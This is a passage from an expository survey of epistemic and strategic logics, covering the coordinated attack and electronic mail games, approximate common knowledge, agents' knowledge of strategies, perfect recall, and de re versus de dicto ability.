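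How Alice can get this knowledge depends on what she knows about delivery times. If messages can take arbitrarily long, news of the deposit must travel from Charlie to Bob and then from Bob to Alice, possibly through others. Ben-Zvi shows that a clock and upper limits on delivery times allow other solutions. In one, Charlie tells Alice about the deposit, and she forwards the news to Bob three days after the deposit. Her messages always reach Bob within five days, so on day 8 she can cash the cheque without hearing from him.

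### Acting at the same time

Two actions are simultaneous if neither comes before the other, so one can treat simultaneity as a requirement of order in both directions, which makes the nesting of knowledge endless. Moses calls a set of actions necessarily simultaneous if each agent performs its action only if all the others perform theirs at the same moment. He proves that if ψ is a precondition of any one of these actions, then common knowledge of ψ among the agents is a precondition of all of them. Like the principle it rests on, the theorem assumes that each agent's local state determines whether it acts.

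Suppose ψ is a precondition of agent a's action. Since agent b acts only when a does, ψ is also a precondition of b's action. Each agent must know the preconditions of its own action, so K_a ψ and K_b ψ must be true when they act. K_b ψ is then a precondition of a's action, so K_a K_b ψ must also be true, and by the same reasoning so must K_b K_a K_b ψ. Continuing this way gives every finite string of knowledge operators applied to ψ, as common knowledge requires. The argument needs no assumption about memory because it concerns a single moment.

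The theorem can also show when agents should act. In the firing squad problem, all agents must fire together at some point after any one of them receives a "go" message. They cannot fire until it is common knowledge that someone has received the message. Moses notes that they can fire as soon as it is, because all members of a group gain common knowledge at the same time.

Some tasks require one group to act simultaneously and then a second group to do the same. In such tasks, the second group needs common knowledge that the first has common knowledge of the trigger. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) studies the communication patterns that can produce this nested common knowledge.

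Halpern and Moses proved an early result of this kind about the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses showed that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

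*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a version in which general a learns whether the enemy is unprepared. Here p means that the enemy is unprepared. If p is true, a sends a message to general b. If the message arrives, b sends a confirmation, a confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost. The first delivery makes K_b p true, the second makes K_a K_b p true, and the third makes K_b K_a K_b p true.

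No number of deliveries makes p common knowledge. In state (n, m), a has sent n messages and b has sent m. Each general knows only his own number, so b cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 0), a cannot distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 0), b cannot distinguish (2, 1) from (1, 1), and so on. A chain of such links connects every state to (0, 0), where the enemy is prepared and p is false. Halpern and Moses showed more generally that no protocol can create common knowledge if every message may get lost. It follows that if a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks.

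### The electronic mail game

The generals' problem requires certainty. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players who accept a small risk may still face the same problem if each looks after their own interests.

Two players each choose a safe or a risky action without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs depend on which of two games they are playing, and only a learns which it is. Let p now be "this is the second game". With the numbers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, the payoffs are:

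| Choices | First game (probability 0.51) | Second game (probability 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both risky | 0 each | 2 each |
| One safe, one risky | 0 for safe, −4 for risky | 0 for safe, −4 for risky |

If p is true, a's computer automatically emails b's computer, and the two computers confirm each email they receive until one gets lost. Each email gets lost with a small probability ε. The players then see how many emails their own computer has sent, and each chooses an action. The states are the pairs (n, m) from the coordinated attack.

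Assume that a plays safe in the first game, where the risky action never pays more than the safe one. The rest of the argument proceeds one email at a time:

1. If b's computer has sent nothing, either this is the first game or a's first email got lost. The first game is far more likely, with weight 0.51 against 0.49ε, and in it a plays safe. The risky action would therefore probably cost b 4, so b plays safe.
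2. If a's computer has sent exactly one email, either that email got lost or b's reply did. The first possibility has probability ε and the second (1 − ε)ε, because the reply can get lost only if the email arrived. The probability that a's email got lost is therefore 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than one half. In that case b's computer has sent nothing and b plays safe. The risky action then pays a less than ½ × (−4) + ½ × 2 = −1 on average, and the safe action pays 0, so a plays safe.
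3. If b's computer has sent exactly one email, either that email got lost or a's reply to it did. The probability that b's email got lost is again 1/(2 − ε). In that case a's computer has sent exactly one email, so a plays safe by step 2. So b plays safe too.

The same calculation applies to every larger number, so neither player ever takes the risk. Each earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average, the same as if they had no email and always played safe. If it were common knowledge which game they were playing, they could earn 2 every time. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because once the emails stop, the chance that a player's own last email was the one lost is always slightly more than one half.

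### Approximate common knowledge

Morris and Shin reply that a long chain of confirmations is a poor approximation to common knowledge, and they propose a probabilistic one instead. A fact is common r-belief (they write p for r) if everyone believes it with probability at least r, everyone believes with probability at least r that everyone does, and so on without end. A pair of strategies is a strict equilibrium if each player would lose by departing from it alone. A pair that is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge is still one when the payoffs are common r-belief for some r below 1.

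In the second game, the risky action is worthwhile for a player who believes the other will choose it with probability at least two-thirds, since ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 4 = 0. The automatic confirmations never make p common r-belief for any r of one half or more, because the sender of the last email always thinks it was more likely than not lost.

The remedy is to send fewer emails. Suppose a's computer sends one email when p is true and b's computer never replies. If the email arrives, b is certain of p, and a believes with probability 1 − ε that b has received it. This makes p common (1 − ε)-belief. If ε is less than one third, there is an equilibrium in which a takes the risk whenever p is true and b takes it whenever the email arrives. They coordinate on the risky action in a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where p is true. Player a never learns that b knows p, so K_a K_b p is always false, but the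 two do far better than players whose computers can exchange any number of confirmations.

Changing the incentives can also help. In the electronic mail game, a player who takes the risk alone bears the whole loss. Morris and Shin show that if both players suffer the loss equally, then under any communication protocol there is an equilibrium in which they almost always coordinate on the risky action, provided that p is sufficiently likely initially. With a shared loss of 4, a player is willing to take the risk if he thinks the other has at least a two-fifths chance of taking it. The sender of the last email can put that chance at slightly less than one half, which is enough. Generals who can be trusted to follow orders do not need these incentives, since their commander can tell a to attack whenever p is true and b to attack if he has received at least one message.

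Approximate common knowledge is less useful when players choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin describe two friends who each pick a spot on a street with a bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and they also want to be close to each other. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each friend's best spot is an average of the other's two spots, weighted by how likely the other is to be at each. So the distance between one friend's dry-weather and wet-weather spots must be 1 − 2ε times the distance between the other's. This must hold in both directions, so both distances are zero, and in equilibrium the friends ignore the weather however small ε is.

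These results show that nested knowledge is a poor guide to what players will do when they accept some risk, because how likely each player thinks the other is to act then matters. The theorems about ordered and simultaneous action still hold, since they concern guarantees.

### Does knowledge take account of strategies?

Alice's plan to wait until day 8 relied both on delivery times and on her knowing that Bob would reactivate the account as soon as he heard about the deposit. Ben-Zvi and Moses evaluate knowledge over the runs that the agents' protocols can generate, so what each agent knows depends on all the agents' protocols. Many logics of strategic ability do not define knowledge this way.

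Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, distinguish two readings of the knowledge operator. Let h be the history so far, and suppose the players are following certain strategies.

- On the *uninformed* reading, K_b φ is true at h if φ is true at every history that b cannot distinguish from h.
- On the *informed* reading, K_b φ is true at h if φ is true at every such history in which the players have followed those strategies.

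The two readings differ in a version of the shell game where the guesser does not see where the shuffler puts the ball. If the shuffler's strategy is to put it on the left, the history after he does so is q0 q1, which the guesser cannot distinguish from q0 q1'. On the uninformed reading, K_g left is false, because "left" is false at q1'. On the informed reading it is true, because the shuffler's strategy rules out q0 q1'.

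The guesser still has no strategy that wins whatever the shuffler does, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false on both readings. The ability operator quantifies over everything the opponents might do, including moves they do not plan to make. The choice of reading matters for formulas about what players know while particular strategies are in force, for example when teammates have agreed on a plan.

The informed reading suits players who can talk beforehand and may share their strategies, whereas the uninformed reading suits a distributed system whose designer may give each component only its own instructions. Maubert and Murano found the uninformed reading in all the epistemic extensions they knew of for ATL and Strategy Logic (a richer language with variables for strategies). Work on distributed synthesis, the automatic construction of protocols that meet a specification, used the informed reading, often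 implicitly. The informed reading can make verification harder, as a later section explains.

Under the uninformed reading, agents do not take account even of their *own* strategies. Suppose the blind agent at the light switch knows that the light starts off, and its strategy is to toggle the switch once. If histories record only states, the agent cannot distinguish the history in which it toggled the switch from the one in which it did nothing, so it does not know that the light is now on.

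Maubert and Murano, following earlier work by Bernd Puchala, show that this problem disappears if agents remember their own actions and everything they observed, always know how many steps have passed, and do not change strategy or means of observation during play. If two histories look alike to such an agent, it had the same information at every step of both, so its uniform strategy prescribed the same actions in both. Because the agent remembers its own actions, it must also have performed the same actions in both. So if it followed its strategy in one, it followed it in the other, and it can rule out every history in which it did not.

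### A card game that depends on knowing strategies

The two readings are extremes, since a player may know some strategies but not others, and may or may not know what the other players know about those strategies. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* uses the card game Hanabi to show why this matters. Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in ascending order from 1 and can give each other only a limited number of hints.

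Three players, a, b and c, take turns in that order. Player a sees that b has a 1 and c has a 2. She could tell b about the 1, and b would play it. A better move, known as a finesse, is to tell c about the 2, because this one hint can get both cards played. If b infers that a would give this hint only when b has a 1, b plays the 1 and c then plays the 2.

Let p now be "b has a 1". In the paper's simplified model, a's strategy is to tell c about the 2 if p is true, and to tell b that she has no 1 if p is false. Suppose a has just told c about the 2. Player b heard the hint but cannot see her own card, so her observations are compatible with two histories, one in which she has a 1 and one in which she does not. If b knows a's strategy, she can rule out the second history, because a would have given a different hint there, so K_b p is true. If b does not know a's strategy, she cannot rule it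 out, because a might have given the same hint there, so K_b p is false.

Player a has to choose her hint before any of this happens, so even if b knows a's strategy, a can count on b's inference only if a knows that b knows it. For a to count on the inference, K_a X K_b p must hold, meaning a knows that b will know at the next step that she herself has a 1. If b knows the strategy but a does not know this, then X K_b p is true and K_a X K_b p is false. As with the dinner, the finesse would work, but a cannot be sure that it will. The difference is that a is now uncertain about what b knows of a's strategy, and she cannot resolve this by watching the cards.

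The paper represents who knows whose strategy with an *information perspective*, which is a set of sequences of agents. The sequence ba means that b knows a's strategy, and aba means that a knows that b knows a's strategy. Longer sequences describe higher levels of knowledge about what others know. Agents always know their own strategies, so the set doesn't need to include this. The finesse is safe for a if the set contains aba. A strategy is common knowledge in a group if the set contains every sequence of group members that ends with the agent whose strategy it is.

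A state in this framework consists of the players' actual strategies, an information perspective and a history. When evaluating K_a φ, one considers the states that satisfy three conditions:

- Every agent whose strategy a knows has the same strategy as in the actual state.
- The history looks the same to a, and is one in which the agents whose strategies a knows have followed them.
- The perspective contains everything that a knows about who knows what. If aba is in the actual perspective, for example, ba must be in the new one.

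If aba is missing, a considers it possible that b has not learned her strategy, and K_a X K_b p fails.

Knowledge in this framework violates negative introspection, one of the S5 principles: an agent can fail to know something without knowing that she fails to know it. An agent who doesn't know a strategy may consider it possible that she does, because a perspective she considers possible can contain more than the actual one. An agent who knows a strategy, however, knows that she knows it. Hintikka rejected negative introspection for a similar reason, but the result is odd for games, because players who have never been told a strategy are usually aware of that. The paper shows that negative introspection holds when all strategies are common knowledge.

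The paper also shows that agents can reach common knowledge of a choice that nobody announces, but only if they begin with common knowledge of how it will be made. Suppose two agents, a and b, have reliably exchanged their inputs, 0 and 1. Agent a must choose one of the two as the output. Her strategy is to take the smaller, and she does not announce her choice. The paper proves that her choice of 0 is common knowledge if and only if her strategy is. If the perspective lacks even one long sequence, such as baba, the corresponding nested formula K_b K_a K_b (a has chosen 0) is false.

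### Strategies as part of the state

*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* makes strategies part of the state differently. Each state records the strategy every agent is using, and the logic treats agent j's strategy, written σ(j), as if it were another agent whose information is that strategy. K_i φ means that φ follows from agent i's observations alone, while the distributed knowledge formula D_{i,σ(j)} φ means that φ follows from i's observations together with j's strategy. A single formula can therefore use both the uninformed and the informed reading, and each knowledge operator in it can take different strategies into account.

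In one of the paper's examples, a program c encrypts a secret bit with a one-bit key. It can combine the secret with the key or with the opposite of the key, using "exclusive or", which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. An eavesdropper e sees only the resulting bit. If the program always uses the key, e learns nothing about the secret, since either value could have produced that bit. But a rogue program could use the key when it is 0 and its opposite when it is 1. It would then always combine the secret with 0, which leaves the secret unchanged, so e would see it.

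Suppose the secret is 1, the program is the rogue one, and e does not know which strategy the program is using. Then K_e (the secret is 1) is false, because e cannot rule out that the program always uses the key. But D_{e,σ(c)} (the secret is 1) is true. An attacker who had planted the rogue program would know its strategy, so the system would wrongly pass a security test based on K_e. Computer security researchers call the stronger requirement, which assumes that the attacker may know the strategy, "nondeducibility on strategies".

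The same operators can describe the finesse in Hanabi. The formula D_{a,σ(a)} X D_{b,σ(a)} p means that a, given her own strategy, can tell that b's observations at the next step will imply p when combined with that strategy. Its truth doesn't depend on whether b knows the strategy, so it doesn't establish that the hint is safe. The logic can also express that b knows a's strategy, as a having the same strategy in every state b considers possible. But b can have this knowledge only if her observations in the model reveal the strategy. An information perspective lets us stipulate that b knows the strategy, and also lets us leave a unsure whether b knows it.

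## Perfect recall as a condition on knowledge

Perfect recall, the assumption that agents retain everything they have observed, has two standard definitions. Game theorists define it as a condition on the points where a player has to move, while computer scientists apply it to everything an agent observes, even when the agent has no choice to make.

### The game-theoretic definition

Game theorists usually represent a game as a tree, in which every decision point has one branch for each action available there. Each player's decision points fall into information sets, and the player cannot tell apart points in the same set. Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953 as the condition that the rules allow players to remember everything they knew at their earlier moves and which actions they chose.

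Each decision point has a list of the information sets the player has passed through and the action she took at each, in order. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) defines a player as having perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same list. Suppose a player chooses α or β and then, having forgotten which, chooses γ or δ. Her second information set contains two points, one with α in its list and the other with β, so she does not have perfect recall.

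Kuhn's own condition requires that if a player can reach one point in an information set by following some strategy, she can also reach every other point in it by following that same strategy. The forgetful player fails this test, because a strategy that starts with α can lead to only one of the two points. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that Kuhn's condition is equivalent to the main definitions that other game theorists proposed later, even for games that never end or offer infinitely many actions.

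They also give their own definition, which treats each choice as the set of complete plays still possible after it. A player has perfect recall if and only if, for any two of her choices, either they share no plays or one contains the other. For the forgetful player, α leaves the plays αγ and αδ, and γ leaves αγ and βγ. These sets share αγ, but neither contains the other. If she remembered her first choice, "γ after α" would be a separate choice that leaves only αγ, and α would contain it.

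Perfect recall combines three requirements, which Ritzberger (1999), in *Recall in extensive form games*, separates. They are independent of one another:

- **Players do not forget what they did.** The player who forgets whether she chose α or β violates this.
- **Players do not forget what they knew.** Suppose a player learns the result of a coin toss, presses "continue" in either case, and no longer knows the result at her next move. She remembers what she did but not what she knew.
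- **A player's information sets have a definite order in time.** This fails for a driver who cannot tell the first of two identical exits from the second, because her only information set comes both before and after itself.

The ordering requirement can fail even when a player forgets nothing. In Schlegel and Sun's example, someone sends transactions to a blockchain without knowing the order in which they will take effect. *Perfect Recall*, an earlier discussion paper by Ritzberger, therefore argues that rationality does not by itself imply perfect recall, but does once the information sets are ordered.

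Players may also want to forget. A buyer may want to inspect information before paying for it, but a seller who allows this risks never being paid, since the buyer already has the information. Schlegel and Sun show that the trade can go ahead if the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless he pays. People cannot credibly make this commitment, but Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents running on secure hardware could.

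### Memory between moves

The game-theoretic definition covers only what players knew and did when it was their turn. Suppose the guesser in the shell game sees the ball go into a shell and then forgets which one. If the tree includes only real choices, the guesser moves once, at an information set with two points, one for each position of the ball. The guesser has no earlier move before either point, so the lists of what the guesser knew and did at earlier turns are both empty, and the guesser has perfect recall under this definition. The tree is the same as for a guesser who never saw where the ball went.

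In *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory*, Giacomo Bonanno extends each player's information from her own decision points to all the points in the tree, and calls the result an information completion. A completion satisfies *memory of past knowledge* if at every point the player remembers what she knew at earlier points. In the shell game, a completion satisfies this condition if the guesser never sees the ball, but not if she sees it and then forgets.

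Bonanno proves that a game has a completion with memory of past knowledge if and only if it meets two conditions. At each of their decision points, players must remember what they knew at their earlier ones. The game must also be a "von Neumann game", meaning that any two points in the same information set come after the same number of moves. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Ann moves at once or only after Bill has moved, and Ann cannot tell which has happened. She moves only once, so she has perfect recall in Kuhn's sense. But her information set contains one point that comes after one move and others that come after two, so no completion gives the players memory of past knowledge. The von Neumann condition resembles synchrony because it ensures that players whose turn it is always know how many moves have come before.

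### Perfect recall and local states

Computer scientists usually describe an agent's information at every moment of a run, using the runs, points and local states introduced earlier. Here (r, n) is the point at time n in run r. An agent's *local-state sequence* at a point lists the local states it has had so far in that run, leaving out consecutive repetitions. For example, if its local states at times 0 to 4 are l, l, l', l, l, the sequence is l, l', l. In the framework of Halpern and colleagues, an agent has perfect recall if its local-state sequence is the same at any two points it cannot distinguish. Its current local state then determines which local states it had before, and in what order.

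The definition leaves out consecutive repetitions so that it doesn't presuppose a clock. An agent cannot tell how long its local state has stayed the same. Van der Meyden's *Properties of Knowledge and Time* gives the example of an agent that goes through the local states aaabbaacc… in one run and abaaaaaaaaaaaaaacc… in another. Both runs reduce to the sequence a, b, a, c…, so they count as the same experience.

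Bulling and colleagues' relation between histories builds in both perfect recall and synchrony, because it compares histories of equal length step by step. To show what difference memory makes, the table compares what two guessers in the shell game know about "left". One guesser has this relation. The other has a clock but no memory, and cannot distinguish two histories of equal length if their last states look alike.

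| History | Is "left" true? | Guesser with memory | Guesser without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | No | Knows it is false | Knows it is false |
| q0 q1 | Yes | Knows it is true | Knows it is true |
| q0 q1' | No | Knows it is false | Knows it is false |
| q0 q1 q2 | Yes | Knows it is true | Does not know |
| q0 q1' q2' | No | Knows it is false | Does not know |
| Any history ending in q3 or q3' | No | Knows it is false | Knows it is false |

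The two guessers' knowledge of "left" differs only while the shells are closed, which is when the guesser has to choose.

Halpern and colleagues give three equivalent forms of the definition. Each describes what must be true whenever agent a cannot distinguish (r, n) from (r', n'):

- **Matching stretches.** One can cut both runs, up to these points, into the same number of consecutive stretches, so that a cannot distinguish any point in a stretch of r from any point in the corresponding stretch of r'.
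- **One step back.** If n > 0, there are two possibilities. Either a cannot distinguish (r, n−1) from (r', n'), or r' contains an earlier point that a cannot distinguish from (r, n−1), and every later point up to (r', n') looks to a like (r, n).
- **Any earlier time.** For every time k up to n, there is a time k' up to n' such that a cannot distinguish (r, k) from (r', k').

The last form means that once a has ruled out a run, it never considers that run possible again. In a synchronous system, the condition is that if a cannot distinguish two runs at time n + 1, it could not distinguish them at time n. The guesser without memory violates this, because it can distinguish q0 q1 from q0 q1' but not q0 q1 q2 from q0 q1' q2'.

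These equivalences depend on indistinguishability being an equivalence relation. Witzel (2018), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, shows that they fail for agents with false beliefs. Such an agent may never again consider a course of events possible after ruling it out, yet still be certain that its past information was different from what it actually was.

Perfect recall can require infinitely many local states. Suppose an agent watches a light that keeps switching between red and green. Its local state has to determine how many changes it has seen, so it needs a new one after every change. The number can also grow exponentially, since an agent that observes n coin tosses needs 2ⁿ local states to distinguish the possible sequences of results. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many local states, so it cannot have perfect recall when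 infinitely many are needed. The guesser in the shell game needs only a few, because nothing changes after play reaches q3 or q3'. If the guesser also has a clock, however, it needs a new local state at every step.

### How the two definitions correspond

Witzel treats an agent's local state as its information set. If we do the same, both definitions require an agent's present information to determine the sequence of its past information. But in Kuhn's definition, the sequence covers only the player's own decision points, includes the player's actions, and keeps repetitions.

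A player who moves at every step, even if only to do nothing, has perfect recall in Kuhn's sense if and only if she has it in Halpern and colleagues' sense, always knows the time, and always knows which action she has just taken.

If a player has perfect recall in Kuhn's sense, any two points in the same information set have the same list of her earlier information sets and actions. The lists are equally long, so she knows how many steps have passed. They end with the same action, so she knows what she has just done. They contain the same information sets in the same order, so her local-state sequences at the two points match.

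For the converse, suppose she always knows the time and has perfect recall in Halpern and colleagues' sense. If she cannot distinguish two points, she could not distinguish the two courses of play at any earlier step either, so the two lists contain the same information sets. They also contain the same actions, because she knew after each step which action she had just taken.

### The axioms for perfect recall

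For synchronous systems, a short axiom captures perfect recall:

K_a Xφ → X K_a φ

If agent a knows that φ will be true at the next step, then at the next step a will know that φ is true. To prove this, suppose K_a Xφ is true at (r, n), and take any point that a cannot distinguish from (r, n+1). Because the system is synchronous, that point has the form (r', n+1). By perfect recall, a cannot distinguish (r', n) from (r, n), so Xφ is true at (r', n) and φ is true at (r', n+1). Since this applies to every point that a cannot distinguish from (r, n+1), K_a φ is true at (r, n+1).

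The guesser without memory violates the axiom. After q0 q1, the guesser sees the ball on the left and knows that the shuffler is about to close the shells without moving it, so K_g X left is true. One step later K_g left is false, so X K_g left is false after q0 q1.

Halpern and colleagues prove that this axiom, together with S5 and the usual axioms and rules for X and U, yields every formula valid in all synchronous systems with perfect recall. Without perfect recall, S5 and the temporal axioms are already complete, whether or not the systems are synchronous, so no axiom linking knowledge and time is needed. Adding common knowledge among two or more agents to the language, while keeping perfect recall, makes a complete axiomatisation impossible. Logics of know-how have a similar recall axiom, which the next section covers.

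Without a clock, the short axiom can fail even for an agent with perfect recall. Suppose a lamp is off at time 0 and on from time 1, and agent a sits in another room where nothing changes. Because a's local state is always the same, a trivially has perfect recall. At every moment, a knows that the lamp will be on at the next step. But a never knows that the lamp is on, because a can never rule out that the time is still 0.

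A weaker principle holds with or without a clock: K_a Gφ → G K_a φ. If a knows that φ will be true from now on, a will know from now on that φ is true. An early draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge* conjectured that this principle was enough for a complete system, but van der Meyden showed that it was not. The axiom that does suffice is considerably longer:

K_a φ₁ ∧ X(K_a φ₂ ∧ ¬K_a φ₃) → ¬K_a ¬(K_a φ₁ U (K_a φ₂ U ¬φ₃))

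The left-hand side means that a knows φ₁ now and at the next step will know φ₂ but not φ₃. The right-hand side means that a already considers possible a course of events in which a knows φ₁ for a while, then knows φ₂ for a while, and then φ₃ is false. Either period may have zero length.

The "one step back" form of the definition explains why this holds. If a does not know φ₃ at the next step, then a will consider possible some point where φ₃ is false. By perfect recall, either a already considers that point possible, or the run through that point contains an earlier point that a considers possible now. In the second case, a knows φ₁ at the earlier point and knows φ₂ at every point after that until the one where φ₃ is false. The axiom implies the weaker principle. If φ₁ and φ₂ are always true, the axiom reduces to K_a Gφ₃ → X K_a φ₃, and applying this repeatedly gives K_a Gφ → G K_a φ.

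Witzel gives an axiom that avoids U, for a logic that describes events one at a time. It corresponds to the condition that every history an agent considers possible after an event meets one of three descriptions:

- The agent already considered it possible before the event.
- It adds one event to a history that the agent considered possible before.
- It adds one event to another history that the agent considers possible now.

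### No learning

The converse of the short axiom, X K_a φ → K_a Xφ, characterises synchronous systems in which a never learns anything. If a will know φ at the next step, it already knows that φ will be true then. Halpern and colleagues define no learning as the mirror image of perfect recall. If a cannot distinguish two points, it must go through the same sequence of local states from each point onwards, again leaving out repetitions. For systems that need not be synchronous, the axiom is K_a φ₁ U K_a φ₂ → K_a(K_a φ₁ U K_a φ₂). If a will know φ₁ until it knows φ₂, it already knows that this will happen.

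The converse axiom fails for both guessers at q0, the start of the shell game. If the shuffler is about to put the ball on the left, X K_g left is true at q0, because the guesser will see it there. But K_g X left is false, because the guesser does not yet know where the ball will go.

The no-learning assumption is too strong for most games. If a system is synchronous and all its runs start in the same global state, agents who never learn can never rule out any run, so K_a φ and K_b φ are equivalent for every φ, and nested knowledge reduces to the knowledge of a single agent.

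### Knowledge that agents lose without forgetting

An agent with perfect recall stops knowing φ when φ stops being true, so perfect recall does not guarantee K_a φ → X K_a φ, the principle that agents keep everything they know. After q0 q1 q2, for example, the guesser with memory knows that "left" is true. One step later the game is over and "left" is false, so the guesser can no longer know it.

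An agent can also lose knowledge when the only thing that changes is what agents know. Suppose b knows p and knows that a does not know p. Then K_b(p ∧ ¬K_a p) is true. If b tells a "p, and you do not know p", a learns p. The formula p ∧ ¬K_a p becomes false, so b no longer knows it, although p is still true and b has forgotten nothing.

Agent a could never have known this formula. If a knew it, a would know p, but the formula would also have to be true, so a would not know p. Before b spoke, a did know ¬K_a p, by negative introspection. Witzel points out that an agent has to lose this kind of knowledge to learn.

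With perfect recall, what persists is knowledge of how things were. Let Yφ mean that φ was true one step ago. In a synchronous system with perfect recall, the following principle holds:

K_a φ → X K_a Yφ

The short axiom implies that if a knows φ now, then at the next step a will know that φ was true one step earlier. Since φ is equivalent to XYφ, an agent that knows φ also knows XYφ, and the axiom then gives X K_a Yφ. By positive introspection, a will also know that it *knew* φ one step earlier, which is the kind of memory Bonanno's condition describes. Without a clock, a may not know when φ was true, but it will always know that φ has been true at some time.

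After hearing b's remark, a cannot know p ∧ ¬K_a p, but it can know Y(p ∧ ¬K_a p). Similarly, when play first reaches q3 from q2, the guesser with memory knows Y left, that the ball was on the left a moment ago, but the guesser without memory does not, since play could also have reached q3 with the ball on the right.

Knowledge of φ persists if φ can never become false once it is true. K_a φ then implies K_a Gφ, from which perfect recall gives G K_a φ. If the game had an atom for "the shuffler put the ball on the left", the guesser with memory would learn it at q1 and know it for the rest of the game.

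### Forgetting one's own actions

An agent that remembers everything it has observed can still forget its own action when histories record only states, as the blind agent at the light switch does. Bulling and colleagues show this with a one-player game. At q1, the player chooses α, which leads to q2, or β, which leads to q3. From q2, play goes automatically to q4, where the player wins, and from q3 to q5, where the player does not. The player cannot distinguish q2 from q3.

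Choosing α guarantees a win, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is true at q1, where 1 is the player. If the player chooses α, the history is q1 q2, which looks the same to the player at every step as q1 q3. The player cannot rule out having chosen β, so K_1 X win is false. The player has perfect recall in Halpern and colleagues' sense if its local state is the sequence of its observations, because its own action is not one of them. It lacks perfect recall in Kuhn's sense if the automatic steps from q2 and q3 count as moves, because q1 q2 and q1 q3 are then in the same information set but follow different actions.

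Bulling and colleagues themselves argue that a logic of perfect recall should not allow a player to know a strategy that guarantees p at the next step, follow it, and then not know that p is true. This happens in the one-player game if p is true only at q2. They regard the problem as technical, because a modeller can include the most recent combination of actions in each state. If several combinations lead to the same state, the modeller has to replace it with several copies, one for each combination. In this game, q2 then records α and q3 records β. If the player can see its own action, it can distinguish the two states, and after choosing α it knows that it will win.

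Histories that include actions as well as states, like those in the framework used for Hanabi, have the same effect. In both cases the modeller must also specify which of the other players' actions each player can see. States that record actions need to record only the latest ones, because an agent with perfect recall remembers each action it has seen.

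## Knowing that a winning strategy exists and knowing which one it is

An agent with perfect recall remembers all the information it has had, but it can still know that some strategy will work without knowing which one. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's ATEL, the first logic to combine knowledge operators with the ability operator, cannot express this difference.

### The robber and the safe

Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a robber in a bank vault. Typing the right code opens the safe, and typing a wrong one shuts the vault door and traps him inside. In their simplest model the code is a single digit, and there are three states before the robber types anything:

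- v: the banker has not yet set the code;
- v0: the code is 0;
- v1: the code is 1.

The robber, r, cannot distinguish v0 from v1, so he cannot follow the strategy "type 0 at v0 and 1 at v1". ATEL still counts it as a strategy, because it allows any function from states to actions, and ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is therefore true at v. K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is also true there, since v is the only state the robber considers possible. Adding the knowledge operator does not help, because the robber knows the rules and can see that such a function exists.

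If the robber can use only uniform strategies, he has to type the same digit at v0 and v1, and ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open becomes false at v. But the problem returns once the banker has set the code, say to 0. The uniform strategy "type 0 at both states" opens the safe from v0, and "type 1 at both states" opens it from v1. So ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at both states, and K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true at v0. The robber knows that one of the two strategies would open the safe, but he doesn't know which.

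This way of judging ability also has the odd result that the robber gains an ability without learning anything about the code. At v he cannot ensure that the safe will open, but one step later he can, whichever code the banker chose. This could not happen with perfect information, because players who can ensure that they will have an ability at the next step already have it.

### Four readings of ability

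Bulling and colleagues sort the possible meanings of "a can bring about γ" into four groups. Each reading in the table implies the ones above it, and the last column gives a case where that reading holds but the one below it does not.

| Reading | What it requires | Where the next reading fails |
|---|---|---|
| A plan exists | Some plan guarantees γ, whether or not a could follow it | The robber before the banker sets the code |
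| An executable strategy exists | A uniform strategy guarantees γ from the actual state | A card player with the king, facing the queen |
| a knows that one exists (*de dicto*) | From each state a considers possible, some uniform strategy guarantees γ | The robber once the code is set |
| a knows of one that it works (*de re*) | The same uniform strategy guarantees γ from every state a considers possible | |

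The card player comes from another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples. Two robots, a and b, each get one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and see only their own. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the ace normally beats the queen. Robot a may swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. The goal is for robot a to end up with the better card.

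Suppose a has the king and b has the queen. Keeping the king guarantees that a wins, since the king beats the queen under either rule. But as far as a knows, b could have the ace. In that case, keeping the king loses, and swapping it for the queen wins only if b changes the rules. So a has a winning strategy but doesn't know that it has one.

If a has the ace instead, it knows that it has a winning strategy. It should keep the ace if b has the king, and swap it if b has the queen, because b might change the rules. Since a cannot tell which card b has, it does not know whether to keep or swap.

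The Latin terms come from philosophy, where *de dicto* knowledge concerns a statement and *de re* knowledge concerns a particular thing. Here they correspond to two orders of quantifier and knowledge operator, with σ ranging over uniform strategies:

- *de dicto*: K_a ∃σ (σ guarantees γ)
- *de re*: ∃σ K_a (σ guarantees γ)

The *de dicto* formula allows σ to vary across the states that agent a considers possible, while the *de re* formula requires a single σ that works in all of them. Suppose the goal is one step away and a has only the actions α and β. *De dicto* knowledge then means knowing that α or β will work, while *de re* knowledge means either knowing that α will work or knowing that β will.

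Herzig and Troquard express both orders in STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of agency. STIT has one operator for "a choice is possible" and another for "the current choice guarantees", so a knowledge operator can go before both or between them. Their blind agent at the light switch knows that it can choose an action that leaves the light on, but it cannot choose an action and know that this action will leave the light on.

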